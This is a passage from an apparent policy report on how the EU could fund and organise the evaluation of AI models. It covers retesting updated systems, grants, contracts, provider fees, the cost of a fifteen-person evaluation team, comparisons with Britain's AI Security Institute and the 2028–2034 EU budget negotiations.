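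With three updates a year, a two-month evaluation of each would take up half the year. But much of the work doesn't need repeating. If a test site kept the records and the doctors' judgements, it could run a new version in hours and look only at the suggestions that changed. If 4 per cent changed, two doctors would each review 120 records at three minutes per record, or 12 hours in total, and the site could report within a week. It would have to replace some of the records regularly, as with any test set that a company uses repeatedly. The LNE service already includes most of the necessary parts, but its description covers a single evaluation.

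Sandboxes can't fill this role, because they run for a limited time before a system goes on sale, and updates come later. The support structures under Article 84 could test updated systems already on the market, but only for the authorities.

If a closed model is hosted by its supplier, the supplier would receive the patients' records used in each test, so the test site needs a legal basis for sharing them and probably has to remove names and dates first. An open model avoids this and lets the company decide when to change versions, but the company then has to fix the model's faults itself.

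If the supplier of a closed model withdraws the old version with 30 days' notice, the company has time for a one-week retest but not for a two-month evaluation, and if the new version failed its test, hospitals would be left without the assistant. The written agreement under Article 25 should require the supplier to keep the old version available until the new one has passed, or for at least as long as the company would need to switch to another model and have it assessed.

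## Who pays, and what the money buys

The Tallinn company can recover the €60,000 it spends on an outside evaluation by charging hospitals slightly more for its triage assistant. Other parts of the work have no paying customer. No firm earns money from a Maltese test set that its rivals can copy for free, and no firm wants to pay to make a regulator better at finding faults in its reports. Public bodies fund much of this work in Europe, and EU leaders are negotiating how much money those bodies will have until 2034.

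### The case for public money

A test set or harness bought once with public money can serve everybody. Companies already give such things away too. OpenAI, for example, paid for the expert reviews behind SWE-bench Verified and let anyone use the result, but it also decided what the benchmark covered and when to abandon it. Companies pay for tests of abilities they hope to sell, such as programming, and have little reason to test a model on letters from a Latvian housing office.

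Public funding also eases the evaluator's conflict of interest, because someone on a public salary doesn't need the provider's next contract. But governments have their own interests. In 2025 Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the AI Act, warned that countries may hesitate to enforce the rules against AI companies they invest in, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The EU has a similar problem with EUROPA, since the Commission chose the consortium and the Commission's AI Office will supervise the consortium's model. A national institute could test that model instead. The problem hardly arises with American and Chinese models, which the EU does not fund.

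Regulators also need staff who can test models themselves. In the hospital case, someone at the AI Office has to notice that 31 of the 78 failed attacks ran out of tokens. The Office can hire contractors, but an official must still write the contract and judge the work. Higher budgets may not be enough to attract such people. Zenner said that "most member states are almost broke" and are losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies.

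### The case against, and the alternative of fees

Public research money arrives slowly. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, ran a call for proposals on evaluating general-purpose models, which the Commission published in May 2025 and closed on 2 October. The Commission then had up to eight months to choose the winners and sign the grants, so work may not have begun until June 2026, according to *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, a page from Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants. The best models also took eight months to go from failing most of SWE-bench Pro to passing most of it. A team that proposed in October to build tests of that difficulty could therefore have found them too easy by the time work began. Defenders of research grants can answer that evaluation methods, such as ways to draw out a model's abilities or calculate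 a margin of error, stay useful much longer than test questions.

Critics also complain of duplication. France's INESIA, the UK's AI Security Institute, the JRC and the AI Office's contractors all need tests of hacking ability. Some repetition is a useful check, but there is little point in building the same practice network four times. In September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, committed the EU to joint work with Canada, the UK and others on evaluating and verifying advanced models, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*. The partners could divide up the expensive parts of testing, as far as their confidentiality rules allow.

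Model providers could pay instead of taxpayers. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission already charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervision. The AI Act has no equivalent fee for model providers. Such a fee would not create the usual conflict of interest, because a company could not choose its evaluator or stop paying after a bad result. If five providers shared a bill of €12.6 million, enough for three teams of the kind budgeted below, each would pay about €2.5 million, or roughly 0.013 per cent of a €20 billion turnover.

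With only five companies paying equal shares, however, the budget would lose a fifth of its income if one of them left the EU market. Equal shares would also be hard on a newcomer such as EUROPA, so the fee should depend on turnover. Fees make most sense for evaluating particular models, since the companies that profit from a model create the need to test it. They are harder to justify for school-exam questions in Irish, which mainly benefit other people, so public money remains the better source for those.

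### Which route suits which job

The sizes and times below come mostly from cases in this field. Those for Digital Europe, the programme that helps bring digital technology into use, are rough.

| Route | Best suited to | Typical size | Length | From call to start | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe grant | New methods | €3–4 million a project | About 3 years | About a year | The grant holders |
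| Digital Europe grant | Shared data, tools and test sites | Up to tens of millions of euros | 3–5 years | About a year | The grant holders |
| Commission service contract | Private tests for the regulator | €1–2 million a lot | 3 years | About 8 months | Normally the EU |
| EuroHPC access | Computing | Up to 50,000 GPU hours, or more under Large Scale | 1 month to 1 year | Days to 4 months | The users |
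| JRC's own budget | Quick studies and tests on secure computers | No separate figure for AI models | Open-ended | No call needed | The EU, which lets others reuse most reports |
| National institute | Sensitive tests, small research grants | Up to £200,000 a grant in the UK | Varies | Varies | Depends on the agreement |
| Prize | Tasks where success is easy to check | €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours in the 2023 competition | Up to 1 year | About 4 months to choose a winner | The winner, sometimes with a duty to publish |

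Who owns the results matters more in evaluation than in most research. Under the Horizon call *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, published on CORDIS, model providers as well as policymakers are to get the resulting benchmarks, and researchers are expected to provide open access unless they have a legitimate reason to restrict it. This helps a start-up that wants to test itself, but it also lets a provider practise on the test before an official uses it. Under a service contract, the Commission can own the questions and keep them secret, so it makes sense to develop the method with a grant and buy the questions under a contract.

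Horizon Europe normally covers all the costs of research projects like these, whereas Digital Europe often covers only half. A university without other income to cover the rest may have to turn down a Digital Europe grant, even when it is the larger one.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) can start work without a call, and it can also commission outside experts. In October 2025 it published six external studies on how to classify general-purpose models and assess their computation, capabilities and risks (Joint Research Centre, 2025). One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), deals with the Act's main criterion for systemic risk. Anyone can reuse its text if they credit it.

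Prizes have so far gone to AI developers, such as the winner of the European Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge. They would also suit some evaluation work, such as finding ways around a model's safeguards, where outsiders could be paid for each confirmed method because a second team can quickly check whether it works. Prizes would be a poor way to fund the maintenance of a question bank, which is ongoing work with no winner.

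### Calls that fund evaluation

The Horizon call had a budget of €7 million for two grants. Ideal-ist records 28 proposals, of which 20 passed the quality threshold. Those 20 requested €75 million in total, more than ten times the budget. Thirteen scored at least 13 out of 15, but only two won grants. This suggests that Europe has more teams willing to do this work than it funds, although a good proposal doesn't prove that a team can run a good evaluation.

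So much competition is also expensive. If each proposal cost its partners €40,000 in working time, the 28 together cost

$$28 \times €40{,}000 = €1.12\ \text{million},$$

or 16 per cent of the prize money.

A related topic in the same round, on better ways to train general-purpose models, had €30 million for 22 proposals, more than four times the budget of the testing topic. Training costs more than testing, so equal budgets would make little sense, but the gap still limits evaluators, who have to compete for staff with the projects that train models.

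Only organisations in the EU and eight other countries, including the UK, Canada and Switzerland, could take part in the evaluation call. This excluded American groups such as METR but not London's Apollo Research.

As of December 2026, no EU call devoted to evaluating large models appears to be open. The money that exists is in these places:

- **Horizon evaluation grants:** €7 million for two projects, which should have started by mid-2026.
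- **AI Office contract:** €9.08 million in six lots. Technopolis Group and the other known winners already have the work.
- **AI in science:** Horizon calls for 2026–27 worth about €100 million, which include partnerships with industry to define standards and benchmarks for AI models, according to EURAXESS, the Commission's portal for researchers. Benchmarks are one item among several, beside exchange schemes and fellowships.
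- **Planned EU evaluation capacity:** due to start in 2027, with no public budget yet.
- **UK Challenge Fund:** £5 million from the AI Security Institute for research on AI security, in grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

Other large calls with AI in the title pay for building AI. In January 2026, for example, the Commission offered €85.5 million for AI agents, robots and advanced materials, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). An applicant could include some testing in such a project, but reviewers would judge the project mainly on what it built.

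### What one team costs

A yearly budget for one European evaluation team shows what these sums can buy. Suppose the team has fifteen people, twelve who test models and three who handle security and administration. Each year it evaluates three models for all four compulsory risks in the Code of Practice, twelve evaluations in all. At the earlier estimate of 320 working days per model, this takes 960 of the testers' 2,400 days. They spend the rest writing new tests, repairing old ones and keeping up with research. For simplicity, the budget counts a dollar as a euro.

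| Item | Assumptions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 15 people at €120,000 each, including employer's contributions | €1,800,000 |
| Overheads | A quarter of staff costs, for offices, travel and legal advice | €450,000 |
| Model access | 12 evaluations at €15,000 in fees, tripled to allow for trial runs and repeats | €540,000 |
| Computing | 32 rented chips all year at €2.50 an hour | €700,000 |
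| Human baselines and studies | Two new sets of 100 timed tasks at €120,000 each, and one study with 200 volunteers for ten hours at €40 an hour | €320,000 |
| Secure facility | Servers for €600,000 that last four years, €150,000 for rooms and guards, €100,000 for outsiders to look for gaps | €400,000 |
| **Total** | | **€4,210,000** |

Staff and their overheads take more than half of the budget. If the team had to pay €200,000 per person to compete with technology companies, the total would rise to €5.7 million. A EuroHPC grant could replace some or all of the rented chips, which would save at most a sixth of the budget. The agent tests and the sealed environment would still need machines that the team controls.

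Model fees are the least certain item. As models improve, evaluators need longer tasks, which use more tokens. If the average run used ten times as many tokens, the fees would rise to €5.4 million and the total to about €9.1 million, roughly what the AI Office's contract costs over three years. Discounts for repeated text or fee waivers from providers would reduce the total.

Gifts of this kind can also make evaluators dependent on providers. In October 2026 the British government announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so it can accept the credits with little difficulty. An evaluator that relied on them might fear losing them after a critical report. The Code's rule on free access after release is a safer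 arrangement, though the provider still chooses who benefits. The EU could ask providers to put credits for the evaluators it funds into a common pool that the AI Office distributes.

### How the EU compares with Britain

The table below uses an exchange rate of €1.15 to the pound and an assumed length of three years for the Horizon projects. The last column is the yearly average divided by the cost of the team described above.

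| Source of money | Total | Yearly average | Equivalent in teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon call on evaluation | €7 million over 3 years | €2.3 million | 0.6 |
| AI Office's six-lot contract | €9.08 million over 3 years | €3.0 million | 0.7 |
| UK notice for evaluation services | £19.5 million over 3 years | €7.5 million | 1.8 |
| UK AI Security Institute, planned budget | £240 million over 4 years | €69 million | 16 |

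The £19.5 million is best read as an estimate of what outside help might cost DSIT, the British department for science, over three years. It comes from DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025), a January notice inviting suppliers to an early meeting about a possible *framework*, an agreement under which the department could order services as needed. DSIT had no obligation to buy anything. The services included model evaluations, attacks on safeguards, studies with human participants, and research on criminal misuse and persuasion. The estimate is about two and a half times the value of the AI Office's contract for a similar but somewhat longer list of services. The institute would presumably pay for any orders from its own budget, so the last two rows should not be added together.

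The institute's budget was £66 million in 2025/26, and DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year for the following four years, which it said would maintain current operations. The extra £120 million promised in October 2026 would raise the planned total by half if the institute spent it over the same period.

The British figure includes the institute's own staff, whereas the AI Office's contract doesn't. Adding the forty people in the Office's safety unit at €120,000 each gives

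$$€3.0\text{ million} + €4.8\text{ million} = €7.8\text{ million}$$

a year, about a ninth of the British budget. The JRC's and ENISA's tests would narrow the gap a little. The British institute also does research that the AI Act doesn't require of the Office, such as work on new safeguards.

The EU does not need to match Britain's spending to enforce its own law. Two teams like the one above could examine six models a year for €8.4 million, about an eighth of the British budget. The Office would then have its own testers, and its safety unit could concentrate on reading reports and pursuing cases. The remaining difficulty is hiring thirty suitable people, most of whom could earn more elsewhere.

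### The budget for 2028 to 2034

The EU's current seven-year budget ends in December 2027. In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for Horizon Europe, nearly double its present size, within a €409 billion European Competitiveness Fund, according to Science|Business' *Horizon Europe is set to continue after 2027 with an enhanced budget*. By June 2026 the Cypriot presidency of the Council, which chaired the talks between governments, had cut the research figure to €167.88 billion (ERA Portal Austria's *Presidency presents MFF negotiating box* (2026)).

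António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, proposed a smaller budget on 21 November. Libnanews' *EU budget* gives the research figures in 2025 prices. The last column below shows how much the evaluation call would receive if it kept its current share of Horizon Europe.

| Version | Horizon Europe | Evaluation call at the same share |
|---|---|---|
| Current budget, 2021–2027 | €89.3 billion | €7.0 million |
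| Commission's proposal | €154.9 billion | €12.1 million |
| Costa's proposal | €140 billion | €11.0 million |

The last two proposals differ by €15 billion, which would change the funding for evaluation by about €1 million. One extra topic in the *work programme*, the document in which the Commission lists the topics of coming calls, would do more for evaluators than the larger total.

The Competitiveness Fund matters because the Commission wants it to pay for digital technology. The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* reports that Costa's plan would raise competitiveness spending by 120 per cent over the current budget. But the fund would be among the areas cut most from the Commission's plan, along with defence and external spending, according to The Business Times' *EU leaders' chair proposes new cuts to EU 2028-2034 budget draft*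 (2026).

The European Parliament's industry committee, by contrast, wants to raise the fund, excluding Horizon Europe, from €234.3 billion to €264.35 billion and set binding minimum amounts for each part, according to CaleaEuropeana.ro's *Deputații europeni propun majorarea bugetului total al Fondului european pentru competitivitate*. A minimum for digital technology would stop other sectors from taking AI's funding, but evaluation would still compete with gigafactories for that money. One per cent of the cost of a single €4 billion gigafactory would pay for the team above for more than nine years. The committee's proposed reserve of €10.11 billion for unforeseen challenges might suit evaluation better, because nobody in 2026 can say which dangerous abilities will need testing in 2033.

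Costa also proposed a 3 per cent tax on large digital companies' income from online advertising, intermediation services and user data. The tax does not appear to cover what AI providers earn from selling access to their models, and the revenue would go into the general budget.

### A dedicated allocation for AI

On 18 November, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists from all 27 member states published an open letter to EU leaders, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). The signatories include the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and DeepL. They want a dedicated AI allocation in the Competitiveness Fund and the next research programme, but did not name a sum. They warn that anything leaders leave out now will not exist before 2035.

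The signatories' arguments concern computing power, capital and the growth of companies, so an allocation on these terms would go mainly to training and using models. Evaluation would need its own share, fixed in law. If the allocation were €10 billion and the share 1 per cent, evaluators would get €100 million over seven years, or about €14 million a year, enough for three teams. The signatories also want leaders to review published targets for investment, computing, talent and adoption every year. Adding a target for evaluation, such as the number of official languages with native test sets, would cost nothing.

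Two of their other demands don't mention evaluators but could create work for them. They want governments to act as early customers for European firms, and they want current EU technology budgets to favour European AI providers. An official who buys a European model partly because it is European has more need for an independent test, both to avoid a bad purchase and to answer competing suppliers who complain.

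The signatories also propose flagship AI institutes, led by scientists and funded jointly by the EU and member states. They would be based on the ELLIS Institutes, research centres that grew out of a European network of machine-learning scientists. Such institutes would bring more researchers into training and probably produce more models. Their main advantage for evaluation would be permanent jobs, because when a project grant ends, nobody is left to maintain the test set. But universities promote people for new discoveries, not for upkeep such as replacing a quarter of the questions every year. An institute that trained its own models would also have the same conflict of interest as DG Translation, so its evaluators would need a separate unit with its own budget.

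*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of experts, instead prioritizes guaranteed access to the most capable foreign models, because building a European equivalent would be extremely expensive. Evaluation would matter more under this strategy, since Europe would depend on models that others had trained. It would also be harder to staff, because engineers learn much of what an evaluator needs to know by training large models.

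### If the leaders miss their deadline

EU leaders failed to agree on the seven-year budget at their summit of 26 and 27 November (Euronews, *EU summit ends in disarray as leaders cling to red lines*, 2026), despite more than twelve hours of talks (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget*). They plan to try again on 17 and 18 December. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said he could not conclude a deal after the end of the year because of France's approaching presidential election. Every member state must agree to the budget, and Parliament must consent. MEPs have approved their negotiating positions on seven spending programmes, including Horizon Europe and the Competitiveness Fund (Mediafax, *Șapte programe de finanțare din viitorul buget al UE intră în negocieri*), but that vote did not settle the amounts.

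If the EU has no new budget by January 2028, the treaties extend the spending limits from the old budget's final year, but most programmes need new laws before they can open calls. Even without a delay, a call that opened in January 2028 and took as long as the Horizon evaluation call would produce its first grants around February 2029. The AI Office's contracts with Technopolis Group and FAR.AI should have ended by then. To avoid a gap, the Commission would have to extend those contracts or commit money for new ones from the 2027 budget, which does not depend on the leaders' agreement.
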